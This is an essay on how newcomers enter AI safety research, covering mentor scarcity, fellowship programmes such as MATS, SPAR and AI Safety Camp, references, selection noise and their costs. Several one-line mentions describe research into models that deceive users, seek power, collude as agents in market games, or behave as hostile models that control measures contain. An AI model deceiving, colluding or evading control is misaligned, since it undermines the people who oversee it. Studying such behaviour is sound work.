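# The chicken-and-egg problem in AI safety careers: mentors, credible work and the programmes meant to supply both

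## How people enter AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm, and of how to build, test and supervise them so that they don't. Much of it starts from a worry about misalignment, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers never intended. Most of the jobs are experimental. Researchers study existing models to find out, for example, whether a model will deceive its users, or which parts of its internal computation produce a given answer. A smaller group does theoretical work, proving theorems about systems that nobody has built yet. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, also sorts the jobs by responsibility. Research leads propose projects and manage and direct a team, while contributors carry out the research. Contributors to experimental work are often software engineers.

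AI companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own safety teams. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI models can do, rely largely on donations. Governments run a few institutes, the largest of which is the UK AI Security Institute, and some university professors lead research groups. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole technical field at about 600 full-time posts, up from about 300 in 2022, with another 500 or so in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These figures are rough because the analyst looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader objected that Google DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people, not the 30 listed. The order of magnitude is probably right, so the field is about the size of one or two large university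 departments.

The field is also very young. Of the roughly seventy technical organisations in that table, more than fifty date from 2021 or later. One commenter recalled at most 30 people doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI in 2015, and the analyst conceded that his own estimate of about 50 was too high. Few people can therefore have ten years' experience in the field. Experienced people do cross over from machine learning and other quantitative subjects, sometimes in under a year according to 80,000 Hours. But in the same guide, 80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of research leads hold a PhD, so training new ones from scratch takes a long time, and that jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers.

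### What a mentor does

A mentor is an experienced researcher who helps a newcomer choose a problem, design experiments and judge the results, usually in weekly meetings. Many newcomers look for one through a fellowship, a programme of a few months that often also provides a stipend and a computing budget. The best-known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Fellowships like this divide their places into streams, each belonging to a mentor or team that selects its own fellows. Applying is therefore more like writing to a long list of professors than applying to a university. Garg, an applicant who reports mostly failing so far, describes it in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* as reading mentor pages, project after project.

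MATS explains that in the stream Anthropic runs, supervisors begin by pitching projects, and fellows get about a week to try some before stating their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project, and the person who pitched it is their main mentor. In one stream in MATS's *Summer 2026* list, mentor and fellow meet for an hour a week to go through the fellow's research log and discuss direction, with daily updates by chat message in between. MATS expects fellows to reach two milestones over the twelve weeks, which in the past were a research plan and then a poster at a symposium that other people in the field attend.

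Accounts differ on how much of a mentor's time this takes. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* page tells applicants to expect at least an hour a week. *What I like about MATS and research management*, an account of the staff job that supports fellows, gives 30 minutes as the default, spent only on last week's research and next week's tasks, while a research manager helps with everything else. Alex Turner's group, Team Shard, is at the generous end. According to his own page for prospective fellows, which naturally presents the group favourably, Turner sees each fellow for about 45 minutes a week and has a weekly lunch in person with the whole team. Some mentors assign the project and read the code, while others discuss strategy and leave the choices to the fellow.

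A newcomer who spends an hour a week with a mentor gains mostly judgement that is hard to find in writing. Researchers call this research taste, the ability to pick promising problems and to know when to continue a line of work and when to drop it. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, which draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, ranks it as perhaps the most essential skill to develop and the most elusive. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a plausible reason why reading does not supply it. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a collection from about the end of 2021, he said that newcomers need a working picture of AI and its risks, that the easiest way to get one is to copy somebody else's, and that this requires being able to question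 it. Newcomers can raise objections with a mentor and get answers, which they can't do with a reading list.

### What counts as credible work

Credible work is research that a stranger in the field can find, assess and trust. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a paper from Turner's group, is a clear example. "Unlearning" means training a model to lose a dangerous ability, but a little further training often brings the ability back. The researchers trained a fresh model to imitate the outputs of the one that had "forgotten", and the ability was much harder to restore in the copy. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected the paper as a spotlight in 2025, as it does for only a small share of accepted papers. A hiring manager who has never met the researchers can look the paper up, see that it passed review, and check the method.

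Newcomers can also show credible work outside conference papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the field's separation from academia, reports that many safety researchers find peer review too slow and post first, or only, on LessWrong, a discussion forum. A careful write-up there, or a software tool that others use, can establish credibility as a paper does, but with a narrower audience. The article also quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, on how poorly some established academics think of the forum. A newcomer may therefore need different work to convince a university supervisor than to convince a small non-profit.

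Work can be good without being credible if other people can't easily judge it. Suppose someone spends four months testing whether a published safety method still works on a newer model, finds that it doesn't, and leaves the code in a private folder with no explanation. The result may be correct and even important, but nobody else can tell, and a busy reader has no reason to spend a day finding out. People can be hard to judge too. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, an organisation that advised newcomers, described some people as "capable, but unassessably so". After advertising a job, he talked to the applicants, including those he had rejected, and found that one who had listed membership of a group had founded it. He also warned against reading too much into weak output from a group project, since a good participant can end up on a doomed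 project or be the only good person on the team.

A calibrated reference can make up for some of this. It comes from someone whose standards the employer already knows, so "one of the best I have supervised" has a definite meaning. Warm praise from a former professor carries less weight because it is easy to get, and MATS Research reports the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Calibrated references come almost entirely from people inside the field. This is why *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, by a former fellow, recommends that new fellows spend their time on the project rather than on job applications, since the project earns them their mentor's reference.

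Marta, an invented applicant, is a software engineer with six years' experience. She can train and modify small language models, and in her evenings she has reproduced the results of a published safety paper. She has no paper herself, and her referees are two managers at a payments company whom no AI safety researcher has heard of. She applies to a stream with three places. The mentor likes her application, but other applicants have papers or a recommendation from a close colleague of his, and he can't risk guessing. So Marta decides to write a paper first. She has eleven ideas, but she can't tell which are worth half a year, which someone tried and dropped in 2023, or whether her first odd result is a discovery or a bug. The mentors who turned her down could tell her in twenty minutes. Without their help, she applies again a year later with much the same application.

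The chicken-and-egg problem affects experienced professionals as well as young people. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and other professions, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. The group is small, but its members don't generally struggle to find work.

### From apprenticeship to organised programmes

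For roughly its first fifteen years, the field had no established way in. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 and a handful of academics later took up the subject, but Krueger told Transformer that most of their colleagues regarded it as "very fringe". People got in by knowing someone, or by doing a PhD near someone sympathetic. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) lists academia, industry and a few non-profits as the ways in, with a PhD as the natural next step. It describes some of the organisations as "talent constrained", meaning that they found it harder to identify people to hire than to raise money. Newcomers who asked what to work on got little help. Raemon (2017), in *What Should the Average EA Do About AI Alignment?*, reports a view then gaining ground: "There is nobody who can tell you what exactly to do, because nobody knows."

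The complaint about too few mentors came soon after. It is hard to establish who made it first, since much of the field's conversation was private. In *AI Safety Research Camp*, published on 2 February 2018, McGrath, Pasek and colleagues made an early public statement of the problem, possibly the earliest. They proposed an event to address the bottleneck of "few experts being available to train or organize aspiring researchers". After asking around informally, they expected to find advisers for a few hours at the start of a project and a few hours at the end, but thought continuous help would be harder to get. They therefore designed the camp to need little of it, with participants working in small teams and experts commenting on the plans and drafts. The first camp was due to meet on Gran Canaria that April, and AI Safety Camp announced another in Prague for October. These were among the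 first organised programmes that people without connections could apply to.

By the end of 2021 the complaint had spread and become more specific. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, under the heading "Chicken and egg problem", Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, said that there was plenty of money but too few organisations to work at, and that starting new ones took experienced people, who were scarce. Remmelt, also of AI Safety Camp, said that mentors rarely came back for a second round, partly because the participants' project ideas did not interest them. An anonymous interviewee pointed to the lack of people who can both do the research and manage others doing it. The interviewer admits that his sample was not random and that he hesitated to bother really senior people, so the interviews mostly show how the shortage looked to people who were less senior.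 When MATS Research asked hiring managers and funders four years later, they too described a lack of senior people who could supervise. MATS Research makes its living by training newcomers, so it has an interest in that answer, but the two groups described the same shortage even though they had different reasons to complain.

Applications to MATS, which grew out of a 2021 mentoring pilot, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and in late 2025 Transformer described the programme's admission rate as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. The estimates above suggest that the number of technical jobs about doubled over a similar period.

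Several kinds of programme try to help people like Marta enter the field. AI Safety Camp and SPAR put newcomers into part-time teams around a supervised project, and SPAR asks its mentors to hold weekly team meetings and regular individual ones. MATS offers about three months of full-time research under a mentor, with a possible extension. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs one of its streams, selects people with a work test, a task similar to the research they would do if admitted. BlueDot teaches introductory courses and ARENA runs an engineering bootcamp, and both can take more people because a course needs less of any one senior researcher's time. AI companies have also started fellowships in which their own staff are the mentors. OpenAI's runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety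 research fellowship* (2026), applicants need letters of reference but no particular degree. Some newcomers join no programme and instead publish a small project of their own, hoping it will show what they can do.

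## Why scarce mentors ask for prior work

Marta's trouble follows from three premises. Mentors have less time than newcomers want from them. Mentors can't easily tell who is promising, so they rely on past work and recommendations from people they trust. Newcomers rarely produce credible work without a mentor. If all three premises always held, nobody could enter the field from outside, yet the number of technical jobs roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Each premise must therefore hold only to a degree, and how strictly they hold determines how many people like Marta the field loses.

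### How scarce mentors' time is

The most direct evidence comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits and government bodies. It presumably knows best the organisations that already hire its fellows, and those may value fellowship references more than other employers do. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, concentrated on technical research and warns that his remarks on policy jobs rest on fewer interviews. He calls the report a synthesis of impressions and doesn't count how many interviewees held each view, so readers can't tell whether an opinion was widely shared or held firmly by a few.

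The interviewees described a shortage of supervisors that money alone doesn't fix. An organisation may have the funds for five more junior researchers but only one person able to supervise them. If that person takes on too many, the supervision gets worse for all of them. Organisations in this position look for people who need very little supervision, most of whom are already experienced researchers.

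The work outside meetings probably takes up more of a mentor's attention than the meetings themselves. Mentors read drafts and code, notice when a project has gone wrong, and give up their own research to do it. Meetings take 30 to 60 minutes per fellow, so a mentor with five fellows spends at most five hours a week in them, which isn't enough to explain the shortage. Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, gave candidates extended trials. How well they did seemed to depend heavily on how much energy she had put into managing them.

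The shortage isn't the same everywhere. Some larger organisations told MATS that they clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount. The supply of mentors is also growing. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, each with someone who had agreed to lead it, and called the round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship so far. The projects are part-time, remote and three months long, so they add up to much less supervision than 137 jobs would.

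But newcomers can't freely choose what to spend that time on. Garg collected the projects and streams advertised by MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal fellowship, and labelled each with its research themes. He describes the projects as "more like a bet than a menu". Mentors offer the work they expect to be valuable, and an applicant with a different good idea may find nobody to supervise it. The projects on SPAR's list are specific. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted people to look inside a model for signs of deception and power-seeking and to stop the model before it acts. Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio wanted help comparing the screening of DNA orders with other kinds of regulation. SPAR first took biosecurity projects in spring 2026, so a year earlier a biologist with Schmitt's question would have found no suitable project there.

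Tallies by theme count some mentors several times, because SPAR can give one project several labels. It labels the Berkeley project as alignment, AI control (limiting the damage a hostile model could do) and mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers). The tallies also don't show how many people apply for each place, so a theme with forty projects may be harder to get into than one with five.

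### What a mentor can tell about a stranger

According to MATS, the dominant signal in hiring is having worked directly with the candidate, or failing that, a calibrated reference. Interviewees put this above credentials, interviews and publications. A paper shows only the finished result, but someone who worked with the candidate knows who had the idea, how often the supervisor rescued the project, and what the candidate did when nothing worked. Because supervision is scarce, a bad choice also uses up time that the organisation can't replace.

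These interviewees were mostly talking about jobs. A mentor choosing a fellow for three months risks less than an employer does, and should be more willing to take a chance on a stranger. But some organisations said that three months is often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

An application contains far less information than three months of shared work. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, LawrenceC (2023) says that first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI PhD programme are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Even a day of interviews yields only a few hours of evidence. Research taste is especially hard to judge this way, because almost everyone's first research ideas are poor. He considers grades, university and number of publications fairly weak signs of later success. He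 wrote the post in about four hours and relies mostly on his own experience, including two rejections from OpenAI without an interview and a workshop organiser telling him he was probably not good enough at maths.

The post also contains rare data from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed people they had met before 2021 and picked out 60 who were junior and already motivated by AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking them up online. On average the later rating, out of ten, was only 0.05 points higher, so the researcher had been neither too harsh nor too generous overall. Individual ratings changed much more, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half of the 60 would have moved by more than a full point, which is a large change given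 that most ratings fell between 5 and 8.

Low early ratings were also less reliable than high ones. People rated highest early on mostly stayed where they were or slipped a little, while those rated low varied much more and tended to rise. The two who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". A mentor who rejects the bottom half is therefore relying on the less reliable ratings to turn away people they will never see again.

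The true error is probably larger than these figures suggest. The researcher admits to reconstructing the early ratings years later, and it is hard to remember a first impression without being influenced by the outcome. The later ratings rely on what a search turns up, which depends partly on who was given opportunities. Someone who impressed a senior researcher in 2019 may have received an introduction or a job as a result, and would then look promising today even if the first impression was wrong.

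Mentors could instead ask every applicant for a research proposal, but experienced people disagree about proposals too. In *TASTE*, a study of whether AI models can judge safety research ideas, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience score 135 proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model had written all the proposals. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers had the same preference 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, overall agreement was 49%. It reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

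This is weaker evidence about people than it looks, because one model wrote all the proposals by the same procedure, and they probably differed less than two hundred human applicants do. Agreement rose to around 80% when a confident researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart. Mentors can probably spot applicants who are clearly excellent or clearly unready. They will struggle to judge the large group in between, and most places go to that group or to people just above it.

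Safety researchers also disagree about which research is worth doing. One commenter on LawrenceC's post points out that many of them think some of their colleagues' work is close to useless, and that it is easy to confuse judging a research direction with judging the person. A newcomer who has spent a year on an approach the mentor dislikes may look worse than one who has done nothing. According to another comment, from late 2024, more mentors had moved towards doing research themselves, and the field, with less capacity to assess newcomers, had come to rely more on simple rules.

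Selectors also accept evidence other than past safety work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying with references from a manager at an insurance company, where he had done red-teaming research (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as an intern, and a professor with whom he had written a paper unrelated to safety. One fellowship, Astra, also took about 17.5 hours of applications and tests. Applicants without a safety paper can show some of their ability this way, but someone has to design the tests and read the results.

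### Whether newcomers can produce credible work alone

The third premise is the hardest to test because people who try alone and give up leave hardly any trace. The closest measurements come from academic publishing. Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, studied who becomes the last author on a paper, the position that many sciences reserve for the head of the research group. *Taking census of physics* (2019) explains the method, which tracks scientists as they move from other positions in the author list to the last one in the same journal. In leading journals, scientists are far more likely to appear as last author if they have already published there as juniors. Sekara and colleagues call this the chaperone effect, in which a newcomer first publishes in a journal with someone who already knows it. They found it stronger in medicine and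 biology and weaker in the natural sciences.

*Taking census of physics* uses a simpler measure that would suit AI safety well. Among physicists publishing in a subfield for the first time, it computes the fraction with at least one co-author who had already published there. The same count for first papers in AI safety would show how often newcomers publish without an established co-author, although it would still miss everyone who never finished a paper.

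The advantage seems to last. *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (2019) compares junior researchers in four disciplines and finds that those who wrote a paper with a top scientist early on had more impact later, even after controls for several other explanations. Impact in this kind of study usually means citations. Good teaching may not explain all of the advantage, because top scientists choose whom they work with and may notice ability that publication records don't show.

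Solo work should be easier in AI safety than in these fields. A software engineer can rent a processor and run experiments on a small open model at home, whereas a biologist can do very little without a laboratory. Anyone can post a result on LessWrong, and reviewers at the main machine learning conferences usually don't see the authors' names. The chaperone effect may be weaker where people need less equipment and fewer collaborators. That is a guess, but if it is right, AI safety should be among the milder cases.

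But newcomers working alone can lose a lot of time. Barnes, who nominally had a supervisor, says in LawrenceC's post that she spent most of a summer internship stuck on what she thought was a deep algorithmic problem but was actually a bug she had introduced at the start. She concluded that technical research wasn't for her. LawrenceC knows many people who went from little background in maths or computing to new and interesting research, mainly by studying on their own, but he says it took them a few years. Even good work can take a while to become credible. A preprint server twice rejected Neel Nanda's study of "grokking", in which a small network suddenly masters a task after long seeming only to have memorised it. A leading conference later gave an updated version a spotlight.

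### A hundred applicants

Suppose there are 100 applicants. Twenty are strong, meaning that they would do good research if admitted, and 80 are weak. Ten of the strong applicants and ten of the weak ones have already had a mentor. Having had a mentor makes both strong and weak applicants much more likely to have written a paper.

| Group | Applicants | Share with a paper | Expected number with a paper |
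|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, mentored | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Strong, unmentored | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Weak, mentored | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Weak, unmentored | 70 | 2% | 1.4 |
| Total | 100 | 10.9% | 10.9 |

The fractions are averages over many such groups. A mentor who picks at random gets a strong fellow 20% of the time. A mentor who considers only people with papers chooses from 10.9 applicants, of whom 7.5 are strong, and gets a strong fellow about 69% of the time. A mentor with only one place therefore has good reason to consider only people with papers.

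But the rule misses 85% of the ten strong applicants who have never had a mentor, compared with 40% of the strong applicants who have. Of the 89.1 applicants without papers, 12.5 are strong, or about one in seven. A mentor looking for strong applicants in that group would have worse odds than one picking at random from the original hundred.

Having had a mentor is also evidence that an applicant is strong. Half of the mentored applicants are strong before anyone looks at their papers, and about 52% of the unmentored applicants with a paper are strong (1.5 out of 2.9). So in this example, someone who wrote a paper alone looks about as good as someone who has merely had a mentor. This is hard on the solo author, but the mentor isn't misreading the evidence.

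Some people do manage to produce a paper without a mentor. Suppose that strong applicants keep trying and have an independent 15% chance of producing one each year. After three years, about 61% (0.85³) would still have no paper, and 39% would have at least one. The true figure could be lower than 39% because some people run out of savings or patience, or higher because some learn enough in the first year to do better in the second.

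These results depend almost entirely on the gap between 60% and 15%. If 60% of strong applicants wrote papers whether or not they had a mentor, the rule would find 12 of the 20 and treat both groups alike. Anything that helps people produce credible work without a mentor narrows the gap. A quick test that separates strong from weak applicants among the 89 without papers would also help, even if the gap stayed the same.

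### Who pays for the first chance

An economist's experiment suggests why too few mentors seek out strong applicants who would otherwise be overlooked. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, argues that hiring an inexperienced worker produces information about how good the worker is. If that information is public, it benefits the worker and later employers, but the first employer bears the cost. Unless the worker can repay the first employer, firms will hire fewer inexperienced people than would be worthwhile overall.

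Pallais tested this on oDesk, an online freelance marketplace. According to the trial's registration, she invited data-entry workers to apply for ten-hour jobs and kept the 3,767 who asked for $3 an hour or less. She sorted them at random into three groups. Two groups, 952 people in all, got the job, one with the site's usual kind of evaluation and the other with a more detailed one. The third served as a comparison. Because the sorting was random, the workers she hired were on average no better than the others, so any later difference had to come from the job and the evaluation. Both the job and the extra detail substantially improved workers' later employment. Among those who had never worked on the site, the workers she hired earned roughly three times as much over the following two months as those she didn't.

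A mentor who takes on a stranger is in the same position as the first employer in Pallais's study. The mentor spends months supervising the newcomer, but much of the benefit goes to the next organisation that reads the reference. The effect of the detailed evaluations in that study suggests that a specific reference would also help a newcomer more than a friendly but vague one.

Fellowships, however, cost far more than the jobs in Pallais's experiment. At $3 an hour or less, Pallais could buy ten hours from each of 952 people for under $29,000 in wages. That sum wouldn't fund 952 fellowships, and money can't buy the scarce ingredient, a senior researcher's attention. Research is also harder to check than data entry, since two experts may disagree about it for years. And every employer on oDesk could see the ratings, whereas a calibrated reference only helps with readers who know the mentor.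 Mentors still have some incentive to take a chance on a newcomer, though a weak one. They get more out of the arrangement than Pallais's first employer does, because the fellow works on the mentor's own question, may write a paper with them and may later join their team, and donors often pay the stipend.

A first chance can also matter long after it ends. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant programme for recent PhDs. It compared applicants who scored just above the funding line with those who scored just below it. Reviewers had judged the two groups almost equally good. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The study found no sign that the winners had used the first grant to achieve more. Winning seemed to be an advantage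 in itself, as a known fellowship on a CV might be.

Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for further grants less often. Rejection also discourages people in AI safety. LawrenceC has spoken to a few people who gave up on the field after rejections from MATS or from REMIX, another research programme, and to many more who were too scared to apply for any technical research position after one bad conversation with a well-known researcher. Judging by the 60 ratings, one rejection is much weaker evidence than these reactions imply. Unlike AI safety newcomers, the Dutch applicants all had doctorates, and so years of supervision, and they were competing for money. They also had fewer chances to try again. Someone rejected by one AI safety fellowship can usually apply to another within months, and a mentor with different interests will read the application.

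## AI Safety Camp and SPAR: part-time projects with a supervisor

Part-time programmes rely on researchers who have no room for a full-time fellow but may have a few hours a week for a small team. Participants can keep their jobs or degrees, but each gets less supervision than a full-time fellow would. AI Safety Camp has run team projects since 2018. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, started later among student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford, and is now the larger of the two.

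### One round of AI Safety Camp

The 11th edition of AI Safety Camp ran online from January to April 2026, and its call for project leads went out the previous September. The camp wanted leads of research projects to have some research experience. A year of a PhD, an internship at a safety organisation or an earlier round of the camp was enough. The project idea didn't have to be original. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organiser and then had until 19 October to improve the proposal.

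The organisers judged only the improved version, so a lead with a half-formed idea got some supervision before the project started. They asked how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, whether a remote team could do it in three months, and whether the lead had the skills and time to finish it. They rejected projects that seemed likely to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

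On 1 November, AI Safety Camp published 27 projects, and newcomers had about three weeks to apply. The projects on its *11th edition* page varied widely. One lead wanted to test how AI agents collude in market games and asked for people who knew Python and PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Another planned to study the emotional risks of chatbots and welcomed entry-level researchers. A third wanted to start a YouTube channel about losing control of AI.

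Each lead then chose a team by 21 December. The organisers used to review these applications themselves, but according to AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* for the 10th edition, they often couldn't tell whether someone suited a project that needed specific skills. Leads usually knew whom they wanted to work with.

Leads and team members worked at least 10 hours a week for 14 weeks, including one weekly meeting. That is at least 140 hours each, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. The camp had no money for stipends when it opened the call, and said that any late grant would go only to participants in low-income countries. The teams presented their results at an online conference at the end. Each participant finished with that presentation, whatever the team had written up, and a lead who could describe their work.

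AI Safety Camp is fairly easy to get into by the standards of the field. The camp received 222 team applications in 2024, and its *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives 159 participants for that year's edition, the most up to then. If each of the 29 advertised projects had one lead, about 130 of the participants were team members, so nearly 60% of team applicants found a place. This is a rough estimate, since some projects may have had two leads and others may never have started.

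### Supervisors who are themselves junior

The camp can take this many people because it doesn't look for supervisors among established researchers. The organisers say they look for "thoughtful research leads who at some point could become well-recognized researchers". Leading one project is also easier than full mentoring. A second-year PhD student may know one question well enough to divide the work among four people, without being able to tell each of them which question to spend the next two years on.

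This lets the camp take many more participants. The first eight editions had 251 participants in 74 teams, while the ninth, which relied on such leads, had 159 with a staff of two. The camp also trains some of its own future leads. Each lead has four or five team members, so if about a quarter of members later led a project, the camp could stay the same size without recruiting leads from outside. The real fraction is probably lower, but PhD students and people from other programmes can make up the difference. SPAR also draws on these people as supervisors, and lets MATS fellows supervise projects close to their existing research.

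Newcomers mainly miss out on research taste. A lead with a year's experience has seen few projects fail and has had little time to learn why. The camp's selection process doesn't make up for this, because it accepts any project with a plausible account of how it would help "under some reasonable assumptions". The camp tells applicants to decide for themselves which projects they believe in, although this is the hardest judgement and they are the least able to make it.

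AI Safety Camp's organisers have named weak selection as a risk. For the ninth edition, which they ran as volunteers, they rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the others. They report that an evaluator who worked for two funders said he was probably "not currently super interested" in most of the projects. This was only one evaluator's view, but the organisers seem to accept part of the criticism, because they plan to examine the assumptions behind proposals more rigorously.

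The references are weaker too. Suppose Marta joins a team led by a second-year PhD student. After 14 weeks he knows her work well, but the mentors she applies to next have never heard of him, and he has supervised perhaps four people, so he has few others to compare her with. A careful write-up and working code would help her more than his reference.

### Whether 140 hours is enough

People often object that part-time projects rarely end in publishable work. For papers at leading conferences this is mostly right, because the teams have too little time. Four people each working 10 hours a week for 14 weeks put in 560 hours, only slightly more than the 480 or so that one full-time fellow puts in over 12 weeks. The team also spends some of those hours scheduling meetings and explaining the project to one another.

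The camp's own reports are positive but give few totals. AI Safety Camp says that some of the 14 teams in its eighth edition had since published a paper or a post and that most were still working. AI Safety Camp (2025) lists papers, community resources and grants for follow-up research among the results of the tenth edition.

Grants are a harder test, because someone outside the team has to think the work is worth funding. AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* for the 11th edition lists about $1.4 million in grants to 11 projects that began at the camp, out of roughly 100 teams in the first nine editions. A project on policy for high-risk AI received $594,000 and one called "AGI Inherent Non-Safety" received $305,000, together almost two-thirds of the total. Most teams received no grants that the camp knows of, though many may never have applied.

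A project can matter without producing a paper by April. A researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says the camp's sixth edition got him into the field and that his project there still influences Apollo's work. The organisers later found six camp alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders. They call the camp a "learning-by-doing training program", and by that description, counting papers isn't a fair test. But someone who needs credible work to win a mentor is better off joining a team that plans to continue after the final presentation.

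### What the camp costs and what its assessment found

The camp is cheap to run. For the 10th edition, the organisers drew up a minimal budget of $58,000, which covered four months' pay for two of them and $2,000 for software. It included no stipends and no ongoing support for teams once their projects began. A fuller version came to $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends of $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member. For the 11th, they offered to run 25 projects on $40,000 in donations and about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, or roughly $2,400 a project. The basic budget for the 12th is higher, at up to $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

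These figures understate the cost, since the organisers have done some of the work without pay. The camp had received grants from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, and after FTX collapsed, the camp froze $255,000 in case it had to give the money back. Its operations coordinator left, and the other two organisers ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

The camp also commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to survey and interview its alumni. While raising money for the 10th edition, the organisers reported a preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 spent per new AI safety researcher. Even $30,000 is well below a researcher's annual salary.

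The estimate warrants caution, partly because people who liked the camp are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. Arb also wasn't fully independent of the camp. The organisers say that the main evaluator had no connection with it, but they list two founders of Arb among its alumni. They also paid for the work, which may have made Arb reluctant to criticise the camp in public.

The largest uncertainty is whether the alumni would have entered the field anyway. People who give up 10 hours a week for three months, often unpaid, are already keen, and some would have found another way in. If half of the researchers behind the estimate would have done so, the cost of each additional researcher doubles, to between $24,000 and $60,000. That would still be a reasonable price, but a survey can't measure the true fraction, because alumni can only guess what they would have done without the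 programme.

The camp may also help people enter the field sooner. Ariel Gil, whose work at AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, guesses that finding full-time work in the field would have taken at least a year longer without the camp. Counting only people who would otherwise never have entered the field misses this benefit. The Apollo researcher makes a stronger claim, that no other formal programme he knows of could have replaced the camp for him. Both are grateful alumni, and the organisers quote Gil in a fundraising appeal, so neither is typical.

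### One round of SPAR

SPAR asks for more experienced supervisors than the camp does. It usually expects mentors to have the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and accepts undergraduates only in exceptional cases. According to its earlier website, it adjusted its standard for a proposal to the mentor's level, so it too has been open to first-time supervisors.

For the spring 2026 round, mentors submitted projects between 5 November and 5 December. SPAR advertised the accepted projects and handled the administration, but each mentor wrote the application questions, chose the team and could reject every applicant. Newcomers, whom SPAR calls mentees, applied by 14 January, heard back in early February and worked from 16 February to 16 May.

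SPAR lets mentees commit 5 to 20 hours a week, and mentors 2 to 10. Over 13 weeks, that adds up to between 65 and 260 hours per mentee, so two people who list SPAR on their CVs can have done very different amounts of research. Each project can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research costs. Mentees are usually unpaid, and in 2025 SPAR told them to expect this.

At the end, mentees present their work at an online Demo Day attended by staff from organisations such as METR and Redwood. SPAR also requires midterm and final reports, according to its *Mentor* listing, so that each project leaves something other people can read. The final report is especially useful when an experiment has failed, because a busy team might otherwise write nothing.

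SPAR claims that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints co-authored by mentees, and that some have appeared at the machine learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS. It gives no count with this claim, and preprints don't need a reviewer's approval. But the claim is plausible because SPAR's mentors have more experience than many camp leads, its mentees can work twice the camp's minimum hours, and many teams continue after the three months end.

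### How selective SPAR has become

SPAR has grown quickly. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn and over 130 the following spring. According to a 2026 job advertisement from Kairos, which runs SPAR, each round has more than 400 mentees, 130 mentors and 2,000 applicants, and there are two rounds a year. That is about three mentees per mentor, so a mentor who gives the minimum of two hours a week has about 40 minutes for each mentee, including time spent reading their work.

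The same figures imply that roughly one applicant in five gets in. Some people who recommend SPAR to beginners still think of it as the easy option, and others object that it no longer is. If SPAR mostly admits people who could have found a mentor elsewhere, it does little for those caught in the circle. SPAR's *Advice for applying* breaks down acceptance in autumn 2025 by how many projects people applied to:

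| Projects applied to | Accepted by at least one |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

SPAR sensibly concludes that people should apply to many projects, but each extra application helps less than it appears to. If each person's applications were independent and equally likely to succeed, people who applied to one or two projects had about a 9% chance per application, and people who applied to eight had about 5%. At 9%, eight applications would have got 53% of people in, rather than the 33% in the table. People who send eight applications probably write each one with less care, or include projects that don't suit them. The groups may also differ in ability, so the table can't show exactly how much a sixth application would help any one person.

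The choice of project probably matters more. In the same round, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular five. If the popular one took three people, it accepted about 1.2% of applicants. SPAR says that well-known mentors and organisations usually draw the most applications. Those mentors' references also carry the most weight, so the shortage of mentorship persists on the most popular projects, even though places on less popular ones are much easier to get.

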